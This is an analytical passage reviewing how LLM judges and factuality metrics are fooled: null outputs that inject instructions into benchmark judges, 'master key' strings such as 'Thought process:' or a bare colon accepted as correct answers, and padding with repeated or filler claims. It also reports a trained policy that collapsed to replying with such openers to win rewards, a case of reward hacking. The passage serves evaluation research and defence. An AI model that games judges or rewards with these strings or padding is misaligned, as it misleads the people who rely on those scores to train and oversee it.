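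| Defence | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 59.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 76.8% | 59.5% |
| Reminder to prioritise the first instruction | 62.5% | 42.6% |
| SmoothLLM, least effective of three variants | 28.9% | 16.8% |
| SmoothLLM, most effective variant | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The reminder lowered the null model's win rate, but only to 62.5%, which would still have ranked above the best verified model. Two of SmoothLLM's three variants stopped the cheating almost completely, but SmoothLLM also ruined the scores of honest answers. Altering only 1.25% of the characters cut GPT-4o's win rate to nearly zero.

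That collapse is surprisingly large for a few typos, since Walsh and Ivan's test scorer gave slightly higher scores to answers with 10% of their characters altered. The collapse may have happened because the researchers altered only GPT-4o's answers and left the reference answers clean, which would give the judge an easy way to choose between two good answers. Altering both might make the defence more usable.

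### Later work on injected text

Answer text that acts as an instruction to the judge is a form of prompt injection, a wider security problem for language models. Later research on it has mostly used attacks other than null models.

*Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (2025) proposes a way to detect injections that force a judge to mark an answer as correct. In general, a counterfactual check changes something that should alter the verdict and tests whether it does. On a benchmark like AlpacaEval, a developer could pair each answer with the wrong question, as Walsh and Ivan did to check their scorer. Genuine answers should then lose almost every comparison, but a null output should do about as well as before because it is the same for every question.

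Li, Xu and colleagues found that judges' robustness to attacks also varied substantially with the prompt template. This suggests that benchmark developers should test their prompts against attacks as well as against human votes.

Some newer judges are still vulnerable to injected text. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks on five judges succeeded up to 73.8% of the time. The most vulnerable judge was Gemma 3 4B, a small model, which doesn't fit the suggestion that judges become easier to fool as they get better at following instructions. These attacks differed from the null outputs of 2024, so the results don't show whether null outputs would still fool the strongest current judges.

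AlpacaEval's documented updates address other problems. The copy on Ecosyste.ms lists a better judge and the length-controlled win rate as the main changes. It also advises against using the benchmark in place of human evaluation for important decisions, such as model releases.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

The null models scored higher on AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking than on its raw one. The length adjustment is meant to make the benchmark harder to game, but it raised the hand-written version's score by 17.3 points. These gains come from the regression used to make the adjustment.

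*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* models the probability that the judge prefers a model's answer to the reference answer as

P(model preferred) = σ(*θ* + *φ* tanh(*d*/*s*) + *ψγ*)

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the training of reward models. The terms inside it are:

- *θ*, the model's overall advantage over the reference model
- *d*, the length of the model's answer minus the length of the reference answer, and *s*, the standard deviation of this difference
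- *φ*, how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length
- *γ*, the difficulty of the question for the reference model, and *ψ*, how much that difficulty affects the comparison

The function tanh flattens out at −1 and +1, so going from 100 to 200 extra words matters more than going from 1,100 to 1,200. To get the length-controlled win rate, the benchmark removes the length term and averages the remaining prediction over all questions:

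length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ(*θ* + *ψγ*)

The result keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and if model A scores 70% against model B, then B scores 30% against A.

The benchmark estimates question difficulty from all the models on the leaderboard, but fits the other coefficients separately for each model. This keeps old scores from changing when someone adds a new entry. It also makes the adjustment for a null model depend on the judge's verdicts on that model. The null model's output always has the same length, so *d* varies only with the length of the reference answer. If the null output wins more often against short reference answers than against long ones, *φ* will be positive, and the regression will treat its shortness as a handicap.

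Suppose a null output is 600 characters long and is compared with three reference answers of different lengths. Let *θ* = 1.2, *φ* = 0.92, *ψ* = 0 and the standard deviation *s* = 1,000 characters.

| Reference answer | Difference *d* | Length term | Predicted win rate | With the length term removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 characters | −400 | −0.35 | 70% | 77% |
| 2,000 characters | −1,400 | −0.81 | 60% | 77% |
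| 3,000 characters | −2,400 | −0.90 | 57% | 77% |
| Average | | | 62% | 77% |

The invented coefficients give results close to the real ones for the hand-written output, which are 59.5% and 76.8%. The adjusted figure is a prediction for answers of equal length, which never occur in the data because the null output is shorter than every reference answer. One can sensibly ask how an honest model's brief answers would do if they were longer, but a null output has no content to expand.

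### The same bonus as an honest short answer

The regression doesn't use information about why an answer won or lost, so it should treat a null output like any other short answer. The published scores are consistent with this. The last column below shows how much the adjustment multiplied each entry's odds of winning (win rate divided by loss rate). The figures are rough because they come from averages over all questions.

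| Entry | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preview, told to be detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% | × 0.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.0% | 40.4% | × 1.7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 15.8% | 30.2% | × 2.3 |
| GPT-4 preview, told to be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% | × 2.4 |
| Null model, hand-written | 59.5% | 76.8% | × 2.3 |
| Null model, optimised | 76.9% | 86.5% | × 1.9 |

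The two null models received about the same bonus as genuine models that wrote shorter answers than the reference.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* had already described a different way to raise scores with short answers. A cheater could cut most of a model's answers down to a few characters and leave intact only those that were clearly better than the reference and about as long. The regression would then associate short answers with losses and answers of equal length with wins, so it would predict a high win rate at equal length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers produced a raw win rate of only 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%.

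Adding a weak penalty on large values of *φ* limits this by making the regression attribute more of the losses to the model itself and fewer to length. The penalty reduced the cheater's score to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw score, and had almost no effect on honest models.

Other ways of adjusting for length had the same problem to different degrees. One method averages two win rates, one for questions where the model's answer is longer than the reference and one for questions where it is shorter. Truncation raised that score by 40.8 points. Another method divides the win rate by a function of the length difference. Truncation raised that score by only 3.6 points, but the method was slightly worse on the other measures, such as agreement with Chatbot Arena.

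### How much length contributed

Zheng, Pang and colleagues take the bonus for short outputs as a sign that AlpacaEval 2.0 is not robust to cheating with length. That is a fair criticism of the adjustment, but the null models did not win because of length. On raw win rates, which include no bonus, the hand-written output still scored 59.5% against 51.3% for the best verified model, and the optimised output came within a point of the best community entry.

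The bonus did little for a constant output that the judge read correctly. It raised the win rate of one adapted attack from a raw 0.2% to only 0.6%.

Any preference the judge had for longer answers would have worked against the null models. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the optimised output had 205 tokens, while the leading model's answers averaged 662. Verbosity bias therefore can't explain why the shorter text won. The result doesn't show that the bias was absent, though, because the judge was probably not comparing the two texts. Near-empty answers that graders accept without a forged prompt are a separate problem.

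## Openers and punctuation marks accepted as correct answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges accept responses that contain no answer, such as a colon or the words "Thought process:", although these judges are given the correct answer and only have to compare the response with it. These responses are ordinary text, unlike the null outputs that won chat benchmarks, which had to imitate the judge's prompt. They are also very short, so a preference for length can't explain why they succeed.

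### A policy that stopped answering

The researchers found the problem by accident while training a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The policy wrote four answers to each question, and the judge compared each one with a reference answer. The reward was 1 if the judge accepted the answer and 0 if it didn't. Early in training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed that short.

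After training the policy, the researchers gave it 5,000 new questions. It replied with only "Thought Process:" to 94.3% of them and with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." to another 3.0%. Most of the other replies were variants of these. The judge marked about 90% of the replies as correct.

This kind of training makes a response more likely when its reward is higher than the policy's average. Suppose the policy's real attempts are rewarded 50% of the time and a bare opener is rewarded 90% of the time. Each opener the policy produces then makes further openers more likely, until they replace the real attempts. The training included a small penalty for drifting from the original model, but it did not prevent the collapse.

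In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a similar case from their own training. A policy learned, without being prompted, to answer with empty symbols and gibberish that the judge accepted.

### Ten responses without an answer

Zhao and colleagues tested how common the flaw was by giving judges ten fixed responses, which they call "master keys". Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

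The questions came from five datasets. Multi-subject RLVR (6,000 questions) and NaturalReasoning (5,000) cover general knowledge and reasoning. GSM8K (1,319 grade-school problems), MATH (5,000 high-school problems) and AIME (933 competition problems) cover mathematics.

General-purpose judges received the question, the response and the reference answer. They had to reply with only yes or no, and to say no if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Every yes to an opener or punctuation mark is therefore a false positive, so the test doesn't require content-matched pairs or a human baseline.

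The table gives false positive rates averaged over the ten responses. The last column gives the highest rate for any one response on any one dataset. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, used its own prompt.

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
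| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude-4 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 87.0% |

For training a policy, the last column matters more than the averages, because one response that the judge wrongly accepts is enough to raise the policy's score. General-Verifier rejected most of the ten responses almost every time but accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of the AIME problems.

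### How vulnerable the commercial models were

According to the paper's abstract, these responses can "consistently" win false rewards from models including GPT-o1 and Claude-4. From the multi-subject results alone, this would look exaggerated, since both models accepted fewer than 1% of the empty responses there.

The mathematical datasets support the claim better. GPT-o1 accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as correct on 37.3% of GSM8K problems, and Claude-4 (Claude Sonnet 4) accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems. Both models were clearly vulnerable, but "consistently" is too strong because each model's average acceptance rate was below 1% on at least one dataset.

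GPT-o1 did worst on the easiest mathematics and almost never failed on AIME, while Claude-4 did worst on AIME. A developer who tested either model on only one dataset could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about it.

Claude Sonnet 4 did not clearly favor longer answers in Soumik's content-matched pairs. A judge can therefore pass a test for verbosity bias and still accept a response with no content.

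The exact wording made a large difference. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a comma as correct 0.3% of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time. Blocking the known phrases would not help much, because new ones are easy to find. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short sentences and words for text similar in meaning to their English openers. GPT-4o accepted one of the results, "Let's do this step by step.", on 50.0% of GSM8K problems and another, "mental process", on 16.1%.

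### Larger judges were not safer

Zhao and colleagues compared seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest empty responses, but its agreement with people on ordinary answers was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.10 out of a possible 1. Acceptance of empty responses rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

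The researchers conclude that mid-sized judges best balance accuracy and robustness. This may be true of Qwen2.5, the only family they tested across a full range of sizes. The two LLaMA3 judges, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both accepted empty responses around 80% of the time.

As with the null models, a judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers did not reveal the problem. Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.88, higher than Qwen2.5-7B's 0.80, yet it accepted about five times as many empty responses.

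### Asking for reasoning, and hiding the question

The researchers tried two changes to the judging method. In the first, the judge reasoned step by step before each verdict, and the majority of five verdicts decided the result. In the second, the judge gave a direct verdict based on the response and the reference answer, without the question. The table shows average false positive rates for the two judges that received both changes.

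| Dataset | 72B, standard | 72B, reasoning and voting | 72B, no question | 7B, standard | 7B, reasoning and voting | 7B, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 34.6% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 34.5% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 23.9% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 81.0% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 51.6% | 6.1% |
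| AIME | 54.0% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Zhao and colleagues say that reasoning and voting fail to make judges more robust. This is a little harsh, because the combination lowered the overall average for three of the four judges, including both LLaMA3 models. But it made Qwen2.5-7B much worse, and on GSM8K all four judges still accepted 78% to 97% of the empty responses.

The study tested reasoning only together with voting, so it can't separate their effects. Voting probably had little effect, because it corrects errors that vary between runs. The researchers set the randomness low, so the five verdicts would usually have been the same.

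Removing the question almost eliminated Qwen2.5-72B's false positives on mathematics but helped that judge far less on NaturalReasoning. The researchers recommend leaving out the question when a judge marks mathematics but advise caution elsewhere, because a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers are equivalent.

### Do judges solve the problem themselves?

Zhao and colleagues offer a different explanation for each range of model sizes:

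- The 0.5-billion model compares the texts literally, so it rejects anything that looks different from the reference.
- The models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters notice rough similarities but can't check details, so they say yes too often.
- The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters can compare answers precisely and remain cautious.
- The models with 32 and 72 billion parameters solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response.

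Zhao and colleagues tested only the last of these, and only in part. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that they had observed the largest models solving questions. In the current version, they report seeing Claude-4 do this but rarely other models, and they present the explanation for large models as a hypothesis. Their evidence is the experiment in which they withheld the question, since a judge can't solve a problem it doesn't see.

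The results for step-by-step reasoning also fit the hypothesis, although the researchers don't make this argument. If judges compare the reference with their own solutions, they should accept more empty responses on problems they can solve. With reasoning and voting, all four judges' acceptance rates fell as the problems got harder, from GSM8K to MATH to AIME. For LLaMA3-8B, the rates were 78%, 43% and 8%.

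Claude-4 doesn't fit this pattern. It accepted the most empty responses on the hardest problems, even though the researchers saw it solve questions more often than other models did. Solving the questions also can't explain why Qwen2.5-72B accepted half of the empty responses on NaturalReasoning when it wasn't shown the questions.

A later result is even harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested judges on 471 mathematics problems. Their Qwen2.5-7B judge did not see the question either, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the problems and a lone opening curly bracket on 69%. In the earlier study, the same model without the question accepted "Thought process:" on 12.1% of MATH problems and on none from GSM8K.

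Both the problems and the prompts were different. Lyu and colleagues asked the judge whether two answers were mathematically equivalent and told it to reject nonsense. They also let it write out its reasoning, whereas the earlier prompt allowed only a yes or no. Either difference could matter, but the result means hiding the question is not a dependable defence, even for mathematics.

The layout of the prompt is another possible cause. Zhao and colleagues' prompt puts the reference answer straight after the response, so when the response is just "Solution", the reference could look like the rest of the student's work. But their prompt without the question has the same order and produced few errors on mathematics. Lyu and colleagues' prompt puts the reference first, and the judge still accepted the opener.

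Neither study paired the empty responses with wrong reference answers, which would test self-solving more directly. In that test, a judge that relied on its own solution should reject the empty responses on problems it can solve, while a judge that failed to detect that the answer was missing should still accept them.

### Training a judge to reject first sentences

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* addresses this problem by training a judge on many examples of responses that begin but never answer the question. The researchers started with 160,000 training examples from earlier work, each containing a question, a reference answer, a response, and a yes-or-no verdict from Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that failed in the collapsed run.

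The researchers then created 20,000 more examples by having GPT-4o-mini answer questions from the same collection step by step, keeping only the first sentence of each answer, and labelling it as wrong. A typical example is "To solve the question, we start by understanding the relationship between multiples and factors." They checked that none of the ten test responses appeared in the training data.

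They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on all 180,000 examples and called the results Master-RM. The table compares them with the untrained 7B model and with Multi-sub RM, a judge from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. Multi-sub RM is the same 7B model trained on only the original 160,000 examples. The last two columns give Cohen's kappa on ordinary answers.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest single rate | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement with people |
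|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM (160,000 examples) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B (180,000 examples) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Master-RM-32B (180,000 examples) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement came before the researchers added any first sentences to the training data. Multi-sub RM already had an average false positive rate of 1.1%, perhaps because Qwen2.5-72B's labels are reliable on ordinary answers and so taught the smaller model to compare answers properly. Multi-sub RM also used a different prompt from the untrained model, which may have helped.

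The added sentences helped mainly on NaturalReasoning, where the average rate fell from 5.2% for Multi-sub RM to 0.7% for Master-RM-7B. This gain is still useful for training, because Multi-sub RM accepted a blank space as correct on 11.5% of those questions.

There is little sign that adding 20,000 examples labelled as wrong made the judge reject answers too often. Its agreement with GPT-4o on 2,500 answers did not change, and its agreement with five of the paper's authors on 500 answers fell by 0.01. On VerifyBench-Hard, a public test of judges that compare answers with a reference, Master-RM-7B was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Multi-sub RM and 80.2% for the untrained model.

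However, the ten test responses are fixed, while a policy in training can try anything. Zhao and colleagues don't report training a policy against Master-RM, which would have shown whether doing so leads to another collapse. They note that their examples cover only the openings of answers, and suggest studying later phrases, such as those that introduce a check of the result.

### Tests on newer judges

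The best-known opener, "Thought process:", now rarely works on some newer judges. Lyu and colleagues tested two open models released in 2026 with 14 strings, again without showing the question. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the 471 problems and "True" on 0.4%, and rejected the other 12 strings every time. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% but the lone curly bracket on 84.7%, so a developer who tested only the opener would have thought this judge fairly safe.

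Lyu and colleagues also tested xVerify-0.5B, a small model trained to check answers. It accepted each string as correct on at most 0.4% of problems, and its accuracy on ordinary answers was 98.5%, with correct and incorrect answers weighted equally. The Qwen2.5 model of the same size resisted empty responses only because it was a poor judge, so suitable training seems to matter more than size.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) graded answers with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which was given both the problem and the answer. In several hundred test cases, the grader made only three errors, each time marking a completely empty answer as correct. The test included 100 empty answers, so the 95% interval for the false positive rate on these is about 1% to 9%.

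Fixed lists probably underestimate the risk, because an attacker can search for strings that work on a particular judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors by such judges, describes a method that searches a judge's likely outputs for tokens that make it accept wrong answers. These tokens raised the false positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review treats this as an upper limit. More realistic additions to an answer produced false positive rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

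None of these newer tests includes a leading commercial model from 2026, so it isn't known whether the failures of GPT-o1 and Claude-4 persist in their successors. Completely empty answers don't need to go to a judge. The software in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* marks them as incorrect.

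## Repeated and irrelevant claims in factuality scores

To compute a factuality score, software splits an answer into short claims, checks each one against evidence, and counts how many are supported. The judges described so far grade the answer as a whole. Repeated and irrelevant claims can raise a factuality score even if the judge has no preference for length and never makes a mistake, because a true claim counts toward the score whether or not it gives the reader new information.

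### The arithmetic of counting claims

First, a language model breaks the answer into claims that can be true or false on their own. "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" contains three such claims. The software then looks for evidence on each claim, and a model decides whether the evidence supports it. Well-known versions of this method include FActScore, which checks biographies against Wikipedia, and SAFE and VeriScore, which use web searches.

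Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give the usual formulas. For an answer with *T* claims, of which *S* have support:

- precision *P* = *S*/*T*
- recall *R* = min(1, *S*/*K*)
- F1@*K* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Here *K* is the number of supported claims expected of a thorough answer. Recall is included to stop a model from getting a perfect score with a single safe fact. Suppose *K* is 20 and an answer makes ten claims, six of them true.

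| Version of the answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Four false claims deleted | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| One true claim repeated 10 more times | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One true claim repeated 100 more times | 106 | 110 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Adding ten copies of one true claim doubles the score, although the answer still contains the same four errors. Deleting the errors, which a reader would want, adds only 0.06. Ten true but irrelevant claims would have the same effect as the copies. The judge has checked every claim correctly in each row, so a more accurate judge would not help.

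Scores also depend on *K*, which researchers can set to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing. Amatya and colleagues found that this can change F1@*K* by more than 0.1 for identical answers. One untrained model's biographies scored 0.44 with *K* = 5 and 0.33 with *K* = 29. If several models in a comparison pad their answers, *K* rises, and a model that wrote only what was needed loses recall.

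### Core and the trivial biographies

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how far a model could raise its precision without knowing much. They hand-wrote two kinds of bad biography for five people. One kind contained only vague facts true of almost anyone in the dataset. The other repeated easy facts in new words and listed the alternatives when a fact was uncertain. They used these examples to prompt Mistral-7B-Instruct for more, then trained that model and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write in each style.

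Their remedy, Core, sits between the step that extracts claims and the step that checks them. It selects a set of claims with the highest total weight, under two main conditions:

- No selected claim may imply another. "He is a professional footballer" and "he plays football professionally" therefore count once.
- Most of the selected claims must actually follow from the text they came from, since the extraction step sometimes invents claims.

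The weight of a claim measures how surprising it is to someone who knows only platitudes about the subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". If *h* is one of these platitudes, the weight is

*w*(claim) = min over *h* of −ln *p*(claim | *h*)

A claim that is nearly certain given a platitude gets a weight close to zero, and Core can then drop it. In the example with ten copies, Core would keep one copy and the answer's score would return to 0.40.

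The table shows the precision of Mistral's answers with and without Core. Medical answers were scored with SAFE, and answers in the other three domains with FActScore.

| Domain | Normal | Trivial | Repetitive | Normal, with Core | Trivial, with Core | Repetitive, with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| Culture and entertainment | 81.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% | 79.7% | 40.4% | 26.4% |
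| Geography | 79.9% | 86.7% | 84.9% | 78.3% | 53.7% | 32.7% |
| Medicine | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

The gains were largest for biographies, where the normal answers had the most errors and so the most room to improve. GPT-2 scored 82.2% with trivial biographies, well above Mistral's normal answers, and Core cut GPT-2's score to 0.7%. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2 (35.4%), probably because it helps only if the model can produce at least one true fact to repeat.

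Jiang and colleagues also tested padding on answers with known errors. They made about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies false and then appended trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted biographies got higher FActScores than the clean ones, but this never happened with Core.

Core lowered the precision of normal medical answers by 12 points, and without human ratings it is hard to tell whether it removed redundant claims or useful ones. It also doesn't handle irrelevant claims automatically. It would give a high weight to a true fact about a different person, because that fact is quite surprising given "this person is famous". Jiang and colleagues therefore describe an optional check that sets the weight to zero if the sentence is off topic.

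### Content-free phrases in summary scoring

Padding can raise factuality scores without adding facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, examined six scores that measure whether a summary agrees with its source document. Five use older or specialised models, and the sixth prompts GPT-4o-mini to grade the summary.

To find phrases that might raise the scores, the researchers looked for word pairs that were especially common in the top fifth of summaries on each measure. This led them to the sentence fragment "the document discusses". They also tried an assertion, "The summary entails information in the document." They scored each phrase alone and then at the end of real summaries.

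Four of the specialised scores, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, rated the phrases alone more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Appending a phrase to a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as having people correct its factual errors. In an example chosen to show a large effect, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a sentence about the UK release of the PlayStation 4 and 0.76 to the same sentence followed by a claim that the summary was faithful.

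The phrases contain no true claims, so counting true claims cannot alone explain this effect. The specialised models may have learned that such wording usually appears in faithful summaries. In another test, closer to the arithmetic above, Ramprasad and Wallace appended random sentences from the source document to summaries that contained errors. The added sentences were true but left the errors in place, and most of the scores still rose at least as much as they did for real corrections.

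The phrases barely affected GPT-4o-mini. Self-praise also did not work on the judges that compared constant outputs with real answers, so prompted judges seem fairly good at ignoring it. But when the source document contradicted what GPT-4o-mini had presumably learned in training, the model rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, up from 0.2% with accurate sources.

### Filler in five reproduced training methods

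Claim-counting scores are now used to train models as well as to benchmark them. Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods meant to make language models more factual. They used each to train the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the results on the same questions, including 495 requests for a biography and 253 general questions from Alpaca-Fact, a set of instructions that call for facts. VeriScore checked every claim against ten web search results.

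None of the methods clearly made the model more factual. With irrelevant claims removed, two results were statistically significant, but one was tiny and the other came from FAITH, a method whose model answered in about one word.

Amatya and colleagues use "filler" to mean claims that are true but don't address the question. They had a language model label each claim as relevant or not, then recalculated precision without credit for the irrelevant ones.

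| Model | Biographies | Biographies, filtered | Drop | General questions | General questions, filtered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 28.3% | 6.8 | 61.8% | 49.1% | 12.7 |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 4.4 | 62.1% | 50.0% | 12.1 |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 5.9 | 59.8% | 48.4% | 11.4 |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 4.4 | 58.2% | 47.1% | 11.1 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 4.1 | 62.4% | 47.1% | 15.3 |

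Filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. On general questions, FactGRPO went from the highest precision in the table to tied for lowest. But the models' scores were close together throughout, and none differed significantly from the untrained model on these questions, so the change in rank may be due to chance.

FactGRPO gets the most attention in the study because of its reward. Its biographies contained filler 36% of the time, which Amatya and colleagues present as a sign of reward hacking, where a model exploits the reward without doing the task better. But 36% is at the low end for the models that gave long answers, whose rates went up to 46%. The filter also reduced precision on biographies more for the untrained model than for FactGRPO. Most of the filler was therefore probably there before training.

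The training run was also too short to show what the method would do at full length. It had 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and updated only a small set of added weights. The average reward hardly moved, and supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 10.1, whereas a policy that had learned to pad would have produced more claims.

FactAlign is a similar case. It trains on a claim-counting score with *K* = 100, which should reward repetition. But in a separate reproduction with a smaller model, the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19% during training, and the average answer got shorter, so a model does not always learn to repeat itself when the score rewards it.

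### How the FactGRPO reward pays for extra claims

The incentive in FactGRPO is nevertheless real, and it follows from the formula. Apart from a penalty for badly formatted reasoning, the reward is

*r* = *S*/(1 + *T*) + λ₁ ln(1 + *S*) + λ₂ × (relevance verdict)

The second term directly rewards more supported claims, but the released settings disable it by setting λ₁ to zero. The third adds at most 0.1, if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer. This leaves the first term, which looks like precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims.

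That 1 has a side effect. Because *S* = *PT*, the first term equals *P* × *T*/(1 + *T*), which increases with *T* when precision stays the same. With 80% of the claims supported:

| Claims | Supported claims | First term of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.76 |
| 40 | 32 | 0.78 |

Once an answer has ten or so claims, adding more at the same precision raises the score only slightly. There is a larger incentive to add safe claims because each one raises precision. In the earlier example, going from 6 supported claims out of 10 to 16 out of 20 raises the first term from 0.55 to 0.76. Higher precision accounts for about 0.18 of this gain, and the larger number of claims accounts for only 0.03. Removing the 1 from the formula would eliminate the small bonus for length but not the larger incentive to add safe claims.

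The incentive is clearest when the model can't answer a question. When Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the FactGRPO model wrote that it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and named some famous designers. The first term gave this answer 0.93 out of 1. The admission alone would have earned 0, because it contains no supported claims about the world. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and got 0.84.

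These examples come from a first run that omitted the relevance term by mistake. Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the term included, and the reward still rose with the number of filler claims. A term worth 0.1 has little effect beside one that ranges from 0 to 1. A simple fix, which they suggest as future work, would be to count only relevant, supported claims in *S*.

A relevance filter would not stop repetition, because a copy of a relevant claim is also relevant. VeriScore counted "was a community leader" twice in one biography, although the second version differed only by a grammatical mistake. It also counted bare song titles as supported claims. A reward would need both a relevance filter and something like Core's check for duplicates.

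### Do relevance filters discard too much?

SAFE already included a relevance check, but Song, Kim and Iyyer deliberately left it out of VeriScore. As Amatya and colleagues report, they objected in 2024 that the check also removed many verifiable claims, so the score no longer reflected how factual the text was. A reader may still believe a false statement that appears in a digression.

Relevance is also hard to define. The new study's rules count a claim as irrelevant if it is mainly about a related person, place or organisation. A sentence about the subject's home town would count as irrelevant, though many biographies include one and many readers like it.

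To test the filter, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where both gave the same label, the filter was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The filter seems too strict, since it removed many claims that both researchers judged relevant even though they had instructions to choose "irrelevant" when unsure.

Amatya and colleagues reply that the reported drops in precision are therefore upper limits. This only partly answers the objection, because they concede that nearly half of the removed claims belonged in the answer. If the filter's mistakes were spread evenly, the true drops would be roughly 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on general questions. The true share of biographies with filler would also be lower than 36%. An evaluation could report the filtered score, the unfiltered score and the number of claims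 so that readers can see the range.

Other parts of the evaluation had larger effects. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for the models that gave long answers, because a true claim counts as unsupported if the source has no evidence for it. Padding with well-known facts also helps here, since they are the easiest to confirm.

### Longer answers on rubric-scored benchmarks

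Rubrics are another way to split a judgment into parts. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, such as asking about a symptom or recommending urgent care. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes harmful content. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is the total weight of the met criteria divided by the total of all the positive weights.

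Repeating a claim should not help on this kind of test, because the list of criteria is fixed and an answer can't meet the same criterion twice. The stock sentence in Walsh and Ivan's test raised the score slightly by meeting a criterion, not by adding length. But a long answer that covers many possibilities is more likely to include what the physicians had in mind, and the benchmark doesn't directly penalize the rest.

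OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges this problem and notes that long answers can raise scores artificially. OpenAI now adjusts its HealthBench scores for length:

adjusted score = raw score − *c* × (length − 2,000)/500

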